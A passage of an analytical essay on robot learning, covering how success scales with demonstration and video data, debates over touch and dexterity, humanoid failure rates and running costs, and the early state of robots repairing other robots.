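X is the number of training places, and β and α are constants fitted to the results, with α negative. The score gives partial credit for each step, so it isn't a success rate. With 32 places, the robot scored about 0.93 out of 1 on the mouse task, and the researchers predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places. These figures imply α is about −0.5, so halving the shortfall from a perfect score takes almost four times as many places. A score of 0.999 would take around 100,000 places, if the formula still held that far beyond the 32 the researchers tried.

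More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping, and about 50 per place were enough for these jobs. Using this method, four people recorded enough data in one afternoon for two more jobs, folding towels and unplugging a charger. The robots then succeeded about 90% of the time in new places. This would suit a company that wants one simple job done at many sites, but each model did only one job. The researchers did not study whether a model could do new tasks, because they thought this would require data from thousands of tasks.

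### Tens of thousands of hours

Companies have since run similar experiments on models that do many tasks. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success on 25 tasks kept rising as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with a similar trend on three types of robot.

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026), by a team at the robot maker AgiBot, gives more detail about which skills improve. The team tested two robots on 100 short tasks, such as wiping, stacking and closing a drawer. The scenes and objects were absent from the training data, and the team did not fine-tune for individual tasks. Each robot attempted each task ten times.

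| Hours of data in the final training stage | Success, G1-OP robot | Success, G2-90D robot |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 31.1% |

The second robot improved a lot even though it supplied less than 2% of the data, so recordings from one robot seem to help another. All four models, even the 300-hour one, started from components that the team had already trained on more than 30,000 hours of material.

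Success depended heavily on how many hours covered each skill. Wiping had 824 hours and worked 77% of the time, while sweeping, a similar movement, had 65 hours and worked 3% of the time. Zips had 16 hours, and the robots failed in all 240 attempts. Across 19 groups of skills, the team fitted this relation, where p is the success rate:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = constant + 1.94 × log₁₀(hours)

Each tenfold increase in hours therefore goes with odds of success about seven times as high. Starting from 10%, a skill would reach about 44% with ten times the data, 84% with 100 times and 97% with 1,000 times. Adding hours could help less than this, because the relation compares different skills and the easier ones may have more recordings. Progress can also be sudden. Straightening objects never worked with up to a total of 5,000 hours of data, but worked 30% of the time with 30,000.

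Training data for rare repairs is limited. If technicians across an industry spend only 100 hours on a particular fault in five years, they can record at most 100 hours of that repair. More data is available if the repair consists of common movements, such as unscrewing and pulling, that people can record on other jobs.

### New tasks and tight fits

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, reports separate tests on familiar and new tasks. The familiar tasks were putting away shoes, packing a bag, and tidying a table and a sofa, but with places and objects that were not in the training data. The success rate was 26% without pretraining on recordings from hand-held grippers, 53% with about 2,500 hours of recordings, 69% with 10,000 hours and 75% with 20,000.

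The last doubling of the data cut failures by about a fifth, from 31% to 25%. If each further doubling also cut failures by a fifth, reaching 1% would take about 15 more doublings and over 600 million hours of data. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from a single small difference. Still, it suggests that robots will need some other way to become reliable, such as practising and correcting their own mistakes. Doubling the model's size helped only slightly, raising success from 75% to 79%.

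New tasks still needed fine-tuning. The team chose four tasks, including refilling a printer and loading a washing machine, and recorded an average of less than ten hours of data for each. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5 with the same data.

Models are improving faster at combining familiar skills in new ways. On a simulated kitchen benchmark, the Xiaomi model completed 80% of single-skill tasks, 57% of multi-step tasks from its training and 32% of multi-step tasks that were new to it. The best earlier model in the comparison completed 15% of the new multi-step tasks.

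Factory work also involves much tighter fits than housework. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated robot arms on jobs such as pushing a square peg into a square hole, and varied the clearance from 10 mm down to 4 mm. For a fixed success rate, they fitted:

log N = m ÷ (P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations, P is the clearance, and m and n are constants. The third constant, c, is the tightest clearance the whole system can approach, however many demonstrations it gets. For the peg, it was 2.35 mm. As P gets close to c, the number of demonstrations needed rises very steeply. If tightening the clearance from 10 mm to 7 mm doubled the demonstrations needed, going from 7 mm to 4 mm would multiply them by about 25.

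Xu and colleagues found that adding a camera to the robot's wrist, or having it learn from a more skilful demonstrator, lowered c, which extra demonstrations cannot do. They tested only one learning method, in simulation. Factories already fit parts far more closely than 2 mm using conventional controllers, which calculate each movement or respond to contact forces and need no demonstrations. A learned model could bring a bearing to the end of its shaft, and such a controller could handle the last few millimetres.

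### Text, human video and simulation

Robot datasets are still tiny compared with the text used to train language models. In 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take a person roughly 750 million hours, about 7,500 times the 100,000 hours of recordings used to train Xiaomi's full model. The comparison is loose because an hour of video contains far more detail than an hour of reading, though much of that detail is repetitive.

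Text was also mostly free, since people had already written it for other reasons. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* says teleoperation is slow, costly and limited by the number of robots, and that the recordings tend to cover a narrow range of tasks. If an hour of recording cost $50, an invented figure for labour and equipment, 100,000 hours would cost $5 million and 750 million hours would cost $37.5 billion. Companies might pay that if they expected to get useful robots. Hand-held grippers make recording cheaper because no robot is needed. Xiaomi also used an AI model to write descriptions for all 100,000 hours in about two weeks.

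Video of people at work is more plentiful than robot data. For *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 104,000 hours filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. They discarded more than half, for example because the hands were out of sight or idle. They pretrained models on between 100 and 50,000 hours of the remaining video, then trained them on robot data. Each doubling of the hours of video improved the models by roughly the same amount. The gains were larger when the extra hours also brought new tasks and scenes.

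In one test on real robots, researchers changed the tablecloth and the lighting. Average success on four tasks was 2.5% without human video in the training data and 67.5% with it. A harder test covered 20 tasks with no further training. There, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised success from 20.0% to 30.5%. So human video helps a lot with changes in appearance, but the gain on the harder test was modest for four times as much data.

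Mixing robot data with human video can also hurt performance. In *UniWAM* (2026), researchers trained models on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with or without an equal amount of human video. They suggest that the differences between human hands and robots interfere with learning when there is little data, and that skills may start to carry over when there is a lot.

Simulation can supply demonstrations without an operator. Xu and colleagues used scripts that knew the exact position of every object, so a computer could produce as many successful attempts as they wanted. But simulated contact, friction and lighting differ from the real thing. *GE-Act 2.0* describes the gap as substantial, and its developers trained their model further on each simulated benchmark before testing it there. When Ma and colleagues tried a model on a simulated benchmark, it succeeded 14% of the time at first and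 93% after training on the benchmark's own demonstrations. Those models were moving from mostly real data to simulation, but a robot trained in simulation faces the same differences when it moves to the real world.

Epoch AI says that Skild AI, whose robot straightened misaligned earphones, relies on huge simulations of many types of robot. The earphone result is a good sign for the approach, but Skild did not show the robot working with other objects.

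### Language models in charge of robots

Cotra expects much more capable AI to learn from far less data, which would make many of these figures obsolete. Today's language models give some idea of how much general intelligence helps in operating a robot.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could direct a household delivery robot. The robot was asked to pass the butter, a job divided into five smaller tasks. The researchers left out the kind of model that produces fine movements, so the test covered only planning and judgement. People did the same tasks from a computer, steering the robot in the same way as the language models. They scored 95% on average, while the best language model scored 40%.

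Those models are now a year old, and a more recent experiment shows how quickly this can change. In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees with no robotics expertise to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, the company's AI model. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a later test in which a newer version, Claude Opus 4.7, attempted most of the same tasks alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands.

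| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks that everyone completed |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

These tasks included connecting to the robot's camera and laser distance sensor. The earlier Claude model got stuck connecting to the robot and could not have done the whole job alone. Anthropic was testing its own product and ran only three trials, but the gap is too large for either fact to explain.

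Claude then failed to fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. After some practice, employees who steered the robot by hand could nudge the ball back to the start by noticing when it drifted and adjusting the next push. None of the original participants managed to write a program that did this either. A researcher with more robotics experience did succeed, and Ilie and colleagues think current versions of Claude very probably could too, with more time and supporting software.

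These results support part of Binder's claim that an AI able to do every remote job could also run machinery. Connecting sensors and writing control software are remote jobs, and Claude is already much faster at them than beginners. Steering a ball takes a different skill, which Claude lacked. That failure does not refute Binder, who agrees that current systems cannot do every remote job.

The expert's success suggests that AI could more easily write or train a good controller than steer the robot itself. That work can also be done remotely, except for the testing. An AI as good as an experienced roboticist would be enough for fetching a ball. Replacing an unfamiliar bearing would require a better AI, because experienced roboticists have not solved that problem.

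A robot can also understand an instruction and still fail to carry it out. In 295 trials, the developers of GE-Act 2.0 asked a robot to pick up or put down an object identified by name, colour, position or some other feature. It went to the right object or container 83% of the time and completed the job 73% of the time. Smarter language models could fix the errors of understanding, which were worst for phrases like "second from the left", but they would help less when an object slips out of the gripper.

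### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks doubts that robots can learn dexterity from the data companies now collect. As Clara Collier summarises his argument in Cotra and Lee, human dexterity depends on a very sophisticated sense of touch, and robots don't yet have sensors that could record the same signals for training. On this view, a million more hours of video would not help much, because video doesn't record touch.

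The human video described above fits his description. Ma and colleagues reduce the movements of a person's two hands to 16 numbers for each moment, which give the position, orientation and openness of each hand. None of the 16 measures how hard the fingers are pressing. When a mechanic tightens a bolt, the hand may look the same just before the thread strips as it did a second earlier. Researchers have begun to address this, and Ma and colleagues mention one project that trains on touch as well as video.

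Collier also gives the common reply that robots could combine a simple pressure sensor with infrared or some other sense that people lack. Self-driving cars similarly use radar and lasers to make up for cameras being worse than human eyes in some ways. A robot can also measure the effort in its own motors, which gives a crude idea of how hard it is pushing.

Binder replies that industrial arms, remote manipulators and amputees' split hooks already do skilled work without good hands. Industrial arms are the weakest example, because engineers have arranged their jobs so that they need little sense of touch. The hook is a better example, but many hooks work by a cable attached to a shoulder harness, and the wearer can feel the pull. Early manipulators for radioactive material also passed some force back to the operator's hands through mechanical linkages.

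Remote surgery is probably Binder's strongest case, since for many years most surgical robots gave surgeons almost no sense of touch. Surgeons learned to judge force by watching the tissue stretch. A model that learns from video might pick up similar cues, at least where the material visibly bends, but a steel bearing on a steel shaft hardly does.

Robots have provided some evidence against Brooks's argument about touch. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key without a force sensor, a job that the person who set the challenge called "a crazy hard precision skill", according to Epoch AI. But the company's robots failed at about half of their attempts at such tasks. They might have needed touch to succeed 99% of the time, or they might just have needed more practice.

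Brooks and Binder could both be right about different jobs. Sight may be enough for carrying, stacking, wiring up large connectors and operating most controls. But people rely on feel to deal with a stuck bearing or a half-stripped screw, which are the sort of faults that come up in repair. Engineers could avoid some of these faults by designing machines that are easier to take apart.

### The same robot with a person at the controls

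Arguments about hands and intelligence are hard to settle in general, but a direct comparison can settle them for a single job. It takes three measurements: how often a person succeeds by hand, how often a skilled operator succeeds by controlling the robot, and how often the robot succeeds on its own. The total shortfall then splits into two parts:

By hand − robot alone = (by hand − operator) + (operator − robot alone)

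The first bracket is the loss from the robot's body and the operator's interface, and the second is the loss from the robot's own control. If people succeeded at a job 98% of the time by hand and 90% of the time by operating the robot, and the robot succeeded 50% of the time alone, its own control would account for 40 of the 48 percentage points lost.

Three of the experiments discussed so far include the second and third measurements.

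| Job | Skilled or practised person in control | Robot under AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Household deliveries, Sharrock and colleagues | 95% | 40% with the best language model |
| Bringing back a beach ball, Ilie and colleagues | Succeeded after practice | Failed |
| Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms, Ai and colleagues | 90.9% average score | About the same |

In the first two tests, control was clearly the main problem. In the butter test, the body and interface can account for at most five of the points lost, while the best language model lost another 55. Neither test is very relevant to Brooks's argument, because neither depended on a robot's fingers. Shirt folding does involve grippers, and the robot's control matched that of experienced operators who were new to those arms. Any remaining errors could come from the arms, the interface or the difficulty of the job.

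Training data gives indirect evidence of what robot bodies can do in many more jobs, since each successful recording of a teleoperated demonstration shows that the robot's body can do the job at least once. The Toyota researchers' models often failed at tasks that people had demonstrated on the same robots, such as fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle. Better control of existing robots would therefore raise success rates in a good deal of moderately difficult work, including some that resembles repair. This supports Cotra's view that software is currently the larger limit.

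However, developers choose tasks that their operators can do, and may discard failed attempts, so the recordings give little idea of which jobs an operator can't do. Hardware sometimes sets the limit. In the GE-Act tests, the robot with the most training data often dropped large containers while shaking them. The other robot had far less data but a wider gripper, and did better, so an operator controlling the first robot would probably have dropped the containers too.

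When a skilled teleoperator fails at a task, the cause may be a weak gripper, or it may be a delayed picture, a poor camera angle or no sense of force. Hand-held grippers offer a way to separate these causes. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of recordings show that people can do a wide range of work with simple grippers when they hold them directly. People using hand-held grippers can also feel resistance through the handle, which many teleoperators cannot.

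The same method would work for the elbow repair, which none of these tests attempted. A technician could replace the worn bearing by hand, then with hand-held grippers, then by controlling a robot that has the same grippers. If the technician failed with the hand-held grippers, the job would need better hands or different tools. If the technician succeeded with the hand-held grippers but failed through the robot, engineers could add force feedback to the controls and try again. If that worked, it would support Brooks, at least for bearings. If the technician could do the whole repair through an ordinary camera and two steel fingers, the robot would need better control.

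## How often robots break down and what repair costs

Better control would let existing robots do more jobs, but it would not stop their parts from wearing out. A general-purpose robot has many more parts that can fail than a welding arm does. Whether that makes it uneconomic depends on how often it breaks down and how much each breakdown costs.

### What wears out

A robot's joints need gears because an electric motor spins fast with little force, while a joint such as an elbow has to move slowly with a lot of force. Most humanoids use harmonic drives, according to Gadget Flow's *The 8 Humanoid Robots of 2026* (2026). These are compact and precise, but they contain a thin steel cup that flexes twice with every turn of the motor and can eventually crack. The teeth and bearings also wear, and the grease ages.

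Any cable that crosses a joint bends when the joint moves, and repeated bending breaks wires. Reflex, a robot company in New York, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. If a robot handled a parcel every three seconds and each parcel bent a wire once, the wire would reach 20 million bends in about 16,700 hours, or nearly two years of continuous work. At three bends per parcel, it would take under eight months. Vibration also loosens connectors, which can cause intermittent faults that are hard to trace.

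Hands combine these problems in a small space. Tesla has designed a hand for its Optimus humanoid with motors in the forearm that pull the fingers by cables, which act as tendons. Elon Musk has said the hand accounts for about half of the robot's electromechanical engineering, according to the newsletter Droids. Such cables rub and stretch, and a stretched cable closes the finger less far for the same turn of the motor. Kulkarni writes in Automation World that tendon-driven hands break and are hard to calibrate, and that most robots in real use have simple two-jaw grippers. Touch sensors are fragile too. Some companies have packed thousands into a fingertip, but none has made them withstand heavy use, according to Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*.

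Batteries wear out more predictably. Figure 03, the current model from the American company Figure, has a 2.3 kWh battery that runs it for five hours, according to NTV's *İnsansı robot dokuz günde 560 kilometre yürüdü* (2026). If a battery lasted 1,000 full charges and a new one cost $1,000, both invented figures, replacements would add only 20 cents per working hour.

Overheating can stop a robot before any part has worn out. In November 2026, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree overheated during a climbing competition on a course of more than 3,100 steps on Mount Tai, and staff carried it down on a stretcher. Unitree did not identify the part responsible (de Boer, 2026, *A Humanoid Robot Got Carried Down a Mountain on a Stretcher*).

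A fixed arm avoids several of these problems. It runs on mains power and repeats movements that engineers have checked for strain. When the power fails, its brakes hold it in place, whereas a robot on two legs may fall and damage several parts at once. An Optimus fell over backwards while handing out water bottles at a Tesla event in Miami (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). A robot on wheels is less likely to fall. It can't climb stairs, but that matters little on a flat factory floor.

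### Sixty joints instead of six

Suppose a robot has n joints and stops working if any of them fails. The joints fail independently, each on average once every m hours. Their failure rates add up, so:

Robot's mean time between failures = m ÷ n

Chance of working t hours without a failure = e^(−n × t ÷ m)

Industrial arms typically have six joints, while current humanoids have from 20 to more than 60, according to Gadget Flow. The results below assume that each joint lasts an average of 60,000 hours, which is an invented figure.

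| Joints | Mean time between failures | Chance of a week (168 hours) without a failure | Chance of 1,000 hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10,000 hours | 98% | 90% |
| 30 | 2,000 hours | 92% | 61% |
| 60 | 1,000 hours | 85% | 37% |

A robot with 60 joints would therefore fail about once a week even if each joint lasted about 10,000 hours, or more than a year of continuous work.

Some joints fail sooner than others. Suppose a robot has 40 body joints that last 60,000 hours each and 20 finger joints that last 6,000. It breaks down every 250 hours on average, and five out of six breakdowns are in the fingers. Doubling the life of the body joints would raise the time between failures only to 273 hours, while doubling the life of the finger joints would raise it to 429. Replacing both hands with grippers that each had one joint as durable as those in the body would raise it to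 about 1,430 hours. But the robot could then do fewer jobs, and the ones it lost might include some of the repairs that make a general-purpose robot worth having.

The formula is an approximation. A fall can break several joints at once, and gears fail more often as they age, so a robot should break down less often than average when new and more often later. An owner can prevent some breakdowns by replacing parts on a schedule, but this means throwing away parts that still work. A robot may also be able to keep working with one faulty finger.

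### Failure records from factories and warehouses

Makers of industrial arms commonly advertise tens of thousands of hours between failures, or several years of continuous work. These claims depend on the load, the upkeep and what counts as a failure, but long service in car factories makes them believable.

Humanoids have no comparable record, partly because few of them do factory work. The research firm Counterpoint, cited by Hindustan Times, found that more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research. Almost all information about their breakdowns comes from the companies that make them.

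Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives the most useful account, covering 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure 02, the company's previous model, took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a welding fixture. It ran ten-hour shifts on weekdays and loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours.

Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" but does not give the number. The robot ran for 1,250 hours, and an engineer might reasonably call either one failure or five in that time minimal for a new machine, though five would mean one every 250 hours on average. Figure also set targets of no human interventions per shift and more than 99% correct placement, but does not report how often the robot met them. At the required pace of three parts every 84 seconds, the robot could have loaded about 160,000 parts in 1,250 hours.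 Pauses in the line or slow early testing could explain why it loaded fewer, so the shortfall isn't clear evidence of breakdowns. BMW has said it will deploy Figure 03, so it was evidently satisfied enough to continue.

The forearm failed more often than any other part. Figure had fitted three wrist movements and their electronics into a tight space there that was hard to cool. In Figure 03, the company left fewer parts to fail by removing a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist and connecting each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer.

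In May 2026, Figure livestreamed its newer robots sorting 249,560 parcels in about 200 hours, or one about every three seconds. Figure had planned an eight-hour test but decided to continue until a robot broke. OODA Loop reported no failures in the first 24 hours, and Live in the Future's *Figure AI’s Robots Sorted 250,000 Packages in 200 Hours* repeats a claim of no hardware failures in the whole run. The robots worked in Figure's own building, where a conveyor kept returning the same parcels to them, according to techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* cautions that the results come from the company's own broadcast.

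The robots took turns during the 200-hour sorting run, recharging about every four hours, and CzechCrunch's *Krade práci skladníkům i streamerům, směje se internet* names five of them. A robot that detected a fault in itself could also walk off for maintenance and call a replacement, so the sorting could continue even if one broke down. That would be useful in a warehouse, but it means the length of the run is a poor measure of how long each robot lasts.

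Even with no failures, a 200-hour run is too short to show much about reliability. Robots that failed once every 168 working hours on average would have about a 30% chance of finishing it without a failure. It would take about 3,000 robot-hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the robots average at least 1,000 hours between failures. A hundred robots could do that in 30 hours, as long as they were not all new.

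Figure has also tested its robot's legs. In October 2026, a Figure 03 walked on a treadmill for nine days, taking 1.2 million steps and covering about 560 km, according to NTV. That is roughly as many steps as Figure estimates for the entire BMW deployment. The robot drew power through a cable, and Figure wanted to find weak points in the hardware. Newsbeast's *Το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ που περπάτησε 679 χιλιόμετρα σε 13 ημέρες* reports that it had reached 679 km by day 13. Its average daily distance fell from about 62 km in the first nine days to 30 km in the next four, so it must have walked more slowly or stopped for part of the time. The test is encouraging for the knees and ankles, but it did not test the hands and forearms at work, and the forearm was the weak point at BMW.

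Xiaomi's humanoid robot feeds nuts into a car production line. The company says the robot's success rate, which covers mistakes but not breakdowns, rose from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% in July. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) calculates that a 98% success rate still means almost eight errors in an eight-hour shift, and notes that nobody outside the company knows how often the robot needed servicing. If a person on $30 an hour took two minutes to correct each error, the corrections would cost about $1 an hour.

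The reports on Tesla's Optimus are second-hand. Tom's Hardware, citing the Taiwanese publication DigiTimes, listed overheating joint motors, short-lived transmissions and weak batteries among the reasons Tesla stopped buying parts for a redesign. TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall Assembly* (2025) repeated a report that Tesla had built up a stock of bodies without hands or forearms. This agrees with Figure's experience that forearms are difficult, but it is better evidence of how hard hands are to design than of how long a finished one lasts. Liphardt's account of rapid progress in hand durability is also a robotics executive's own claim.

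Even less data is available for other companies. Edwards credits Agility Robotics' humanoids with proven results in warehouses, but gives no hours or failure counts. Such figures are also hard to find for UBTech, a Chinese company whose humanoids have worked in car factories. Alberto Rodriguez, who leads the development of Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid, told a conference in May 2026 that unless the company made the robot reliable before building hundreds of thousands, every one would become a headache. His remarks, reported in the Korean newspaper 머니투데이's *로봇 춤 넘어 진짜 '공장 직원' 됐다…현장서 본 패러다임 대전환* (2026), suggest that he does not consider the problem solved.

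### The cost of an hour's work

The cost of running a robot has three main parts:

Cost per working hour = P ÷ L + R ÷ M + (D × c) ÷ M

P is the robot's price, L is its working life in hours, R is the cost of a repair, and M is the mean time between failures. D is the number of hours the robot is out of action after each failure, and c is the owner's cost for each of those hours, such as wages for idle staff. The robot's missed earnings are not part of c, because the total is compared with what the robot earns per working hour.

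Take a $30,000 robot with a working life of 20,000 hours that breaks down every 500 hours. A repair costs $1,000, made up of $700 for parts and five hours of labour at $60 an hour. The robot is out of action for 20 hours each time, leaving one worker idle at $30 an hour. These figures are illustrative, and they give:

$30,000 ÷ 20,000 + $1,000 ÷ 500 + (20 × $30) ÷ 500 = $1.50 + $2.00 + $1.20 = $4.70

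If the robot works as fast as a person whose labour costs $30 an hour, about $25 an hour is left for supervision, electricity and profit. Electricity costs little, because Figure 03 uses less than half a kilowatt, judging by its battery specifications.

A price of $30,000 is low for a humanoid that can do factory work. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, or about $23,000, but many buyers use such robots for research or shows. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* cites a NEXERY study that prices a complete humanoid system at 2.2–4.9 million Czech crowns, very roughly $100,000–230,000. NEXERY expects the price to fall to about 1.3 million crowns, or about $60,000, by the end of the decade.

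### Lee's robot that fails every week

Lee's example of an uneconomic robot has an elbow motor that wears out after a week. At $30 an hour, the robot would earn about $5,000 in those 168 hours. The owner would lose about $25,000 a week if each failure meant replacing the whole $30,000 body, but would keep about $4,000 a week if a $1,000 repair fixed the elbow.

Wear on the rest of the robot and 20 hours of idle staff time would reduce that to about $3,200. The total cost would then be $11 an hour, so a robot that fails every week can be profitable if it works at human speed and somebody nearby can repair it cheaply. At a third of human speed, it would bring in only $10 an hour, so it would make a small loss.

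Replacing the whole robot at every failure would break even, before any other costs, at:

Break-even life = price × (robot's time for a job ÷ person's time) ÷ wage

A $30,000 robot working at human speed has to last 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work, to break even. Most robots in Epoch AI's review were 3–10 times slower than people, which would raise that to 3,000–10,000 hours. Those lifetimes would be hard to reach without repairs, but an owner would normally repair a robot many times before scrapping it.

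If the robot can be repaired, it can fail much more often. The table uses the costs from the $30,000 example and assumes that parts for a $100,000 robot cost proportionately more, as Coco Robotics found with its delivery robots.

| Robot's speed | Earnings per hour | Shortest affordable time between failures, $30,000 robot | Same, $100,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | $30 | 56 hours | 129 hours |
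| Three times slower | $10 | 188 hours | 647 hours |
| Ten times slower | $3 | 1,067 hours | Never pays for itself |

Sending the robot back to the factory, as Lee imagines, is much more expensive than repairing it on site. If the robot were away for a week each time, the idle worker would cost $30 for every hour the robot worked, which would use up everything the robot earned. The owner could avoid this by buying a second robot and alternating the two each week. That would tie up another $30,000, but each robot would wear out half as fast.

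The second robot is worth buying only if both robots stay in use long enough. Figure retired its entire Figure 02 fleet after releasing Figure 03, so a robot's working life can end before its parts wear out. If a company scrapped a $30,000 robot after 1,250 hours, the total logged at BMW, the purchase price alone would come to $24 an hour.

### Price, repair labour and downtime

Changing one assumption at a time in the $4.70 example shows which costs matter most.

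| Change | Robot | Repairs | Lost time | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.50 | $2.00 | $1.20 | $4.70 |
| Repair labour costs five times as much | $1.50 | $4.40 | $1.20 | $7.10 |
| Robot costs $200,000, with the same repair bills | $10.00 | $2.00 | $1.20 | $13.20 |
| Robot costs $200,000, and parts rise in proportion | $10.00 | $9.93 | $1.20 | $21.13 |
| Each repair takes a week | $1.50 | $2.00 | $10.08 | $13.58 |
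| Each lost hour stops a line and costs $1,000 | $1.50 | $2.00 | $40.00 | $43.50 |
| A spare robot takes over within an hour | $1.50 | $2.00 | $0.06 | $3.56 |
| Robot fails every 50 hours | $1.50 | $20.00 | $12.00 | $33.50 |

Lost time can matter most because it costs anywhere from a few cents to $40 an hour, depending mainly on how the owner organises the factory. A robot that feeds a production line needs a spare nearby, while one that tidies a storeroom can wait for a technician. Figure's parcel robots call their own replacements, which is sensible for jobs where any robot of the same model can step in.

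Once spares are available, the robot's price matters most, because an expensive robot usually has expensive parts. Suppose Figure 02 had cost $200,000, with parts in proportion and the other figures unchanged. It would have cost about $14 an hour to run if it had failed once in its 1,250 hours at BMW, and $32 if it had failed five times, which is slightly more than the person it replaced. Figure did not report how many times the robot failed, and that number could decide whether such a robot was worth buying.

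Each time the hours between failures double, the extra saving is smaller. In the $30,000 example, going from 500 hours to 1,000 saves $1.60 an hour, but going from 5,000 to 10,000 saves only 16 cents. So a cheap humanoid does not have to be as reliable as an industrial arm to be worth using.

Repair labour has the smallest effect on cost in the table, but it matters more for whether factories could run without people. A robot that worked around the clock, failed every 168 hours and was out of action for 20 hours each time would break down about 47 times a year. At five hours per repair, one full-time technician could look after eight or nine such robots, which together would do the work of more than 30 people if they worked at human speed. Lee accepts in Cotra and Lee that an AI needing only a thousand robot bodies could cope with weekly breakdowns by constantly repairing or replacing them.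 But 100 million such robots, the low end of his range for a full workforce, would need nearly 12 million technicians, unless robots could do the repairs.

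## Whether robots can repair robots

No robot appears to have replaced a failed elbow motor entirely by itself. Robots have done most of the separate steps, but on different machines and usually with parts in known positions. People therefore still do the repairs, and they have more to do as the number of robots grows.

### Why repair is harder than production

A robot on a production line handles new parts that match their drawings, and it makes the same movements thousands of times. A repair robot starts with a machine in an unknown condition. If a robot arm's elbow joint has begun to drift, the repair robot has to work out whether the cause is the gears, a bearing, a cable or a sensor before it can choose its movements.

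The parts may no longer match their drawings either. *Data sheet AgiProbot Inspection Station*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, lists deformation, cracks and corrosion as typical wear on used products such as starter motors, and says that people do most of the inspection for such wear in industry. Fraunhofer, a German applied research organisation, says that rusty or stripped screws and glued joints make it harder to take old electronics apart without damage.

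Parts are also usually harder to reach during repair than during assembly. Fitting a motor and then five other parts over it takes six operations. Replacing the motor takes 12, because the repairer has to remove the five parts, take out the old motor, fit the new one and put the five parts back.

Some faults are common enough for robots to practise repairing them. Suppose 10,000 robots each need 20 repairs a year, or 200,000 in total. If ten common faults cause half of these repairs, each fault occurs 10,000 times a year. If 5,000 rare faults cause the other half, each occurs only 20 times. Robots could therefore take over half the repairs and still be far from replacing technicians, because they would get little practice at repairing each rare fault.

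### Replacing an elbow motor

Repair starts with finding the fault. In 2019, University of Tokyo researchers showed a PR2 research robot tightening its own screws, using design data that gave the location of every screw, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Japanese Researchers Teaching Robots to Repair Themselves*. The robot could tell when its pose did not match its digital model, but not which screw was loose. A faulty elbow joint presents a similar problem, because a failing bearing and worn gears can both make the joint harder to turn.

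The repair steps that researchers have tested most carefully are opening a machine and removing its screws. *From CAD to POMDP* (Baumgärtner, Hansjosten and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at KIT that takes worn products apart. Its software works out from the design files which directions each part can move in, and an inspection supplies the probability that a part is stuck. The software then looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest expected time, with a penalty for damaging valuable parts. After each action, a depth camera checks whether the part has moved, and the software changes the plan if it hasn't.

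In a test with small random errors in the estimated position of a screw, the robot removed the screw 60% of the time. When it searched in a spiral for the screw head, it succeeded in all 30 attempts. It also pulled out each of the other parts it tried in all 30 attempts. Even so, a robot with a true success rate of 90% would have about a 4% chance of 30 successes in a row. At 90% per screw and without retries, it would remove all eight screws from a cover only 43% of the time.

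For a physical test on an electric motor, a researcher screwed one screw back in to imitate a stuck one. The robot detected that the screw was still there and milled off the lid instead. Whether to try a doubtful screw at all depends on how long each option takes. If trying it takes u seconds, milling takes m seconds, and the chance that it is stuck is q, then:

Expected time if the robot tries the screw first = u + q × m

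Time if it mills straight away = m

Trying to unscrew first is faster on average if q, the chance that the screw is stuck, is less than 1 − u ÷ m, where u is the time spent trying and m is the time milling takes. If trying takes 30 seconds and milling takes 120 (both invented figures), the robot should try first unless the chance that the screw is stuck is above 75%.

Milling is a sensible way to recover a rotor from a scrapped motor, but a robot's elbow repaired this way would need a new lid. Baumgärtner and colleagues did not test reassembly, and they assumed that the camera always detected stuck and missing parts correctly. Their other robot had no milling tool, so in simulation it could not get past a stuck screw on an angle grinder. Loosening the screw would be better for repair, and Fertigungstechnik's *One life is not enough* (2025) describes a Fraunhofer demonstrator built to loosen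 dirty or worn screws on electric-car motors.

The technician then disconnects the cables. Google DeepMind's robot has plugged cables into the front of a computer and unplugged them, according to Epoch AI. A connector inside an elbow would be harder to unplug, since it may have a locking clip and sit only a few millimetres from the gearbox.

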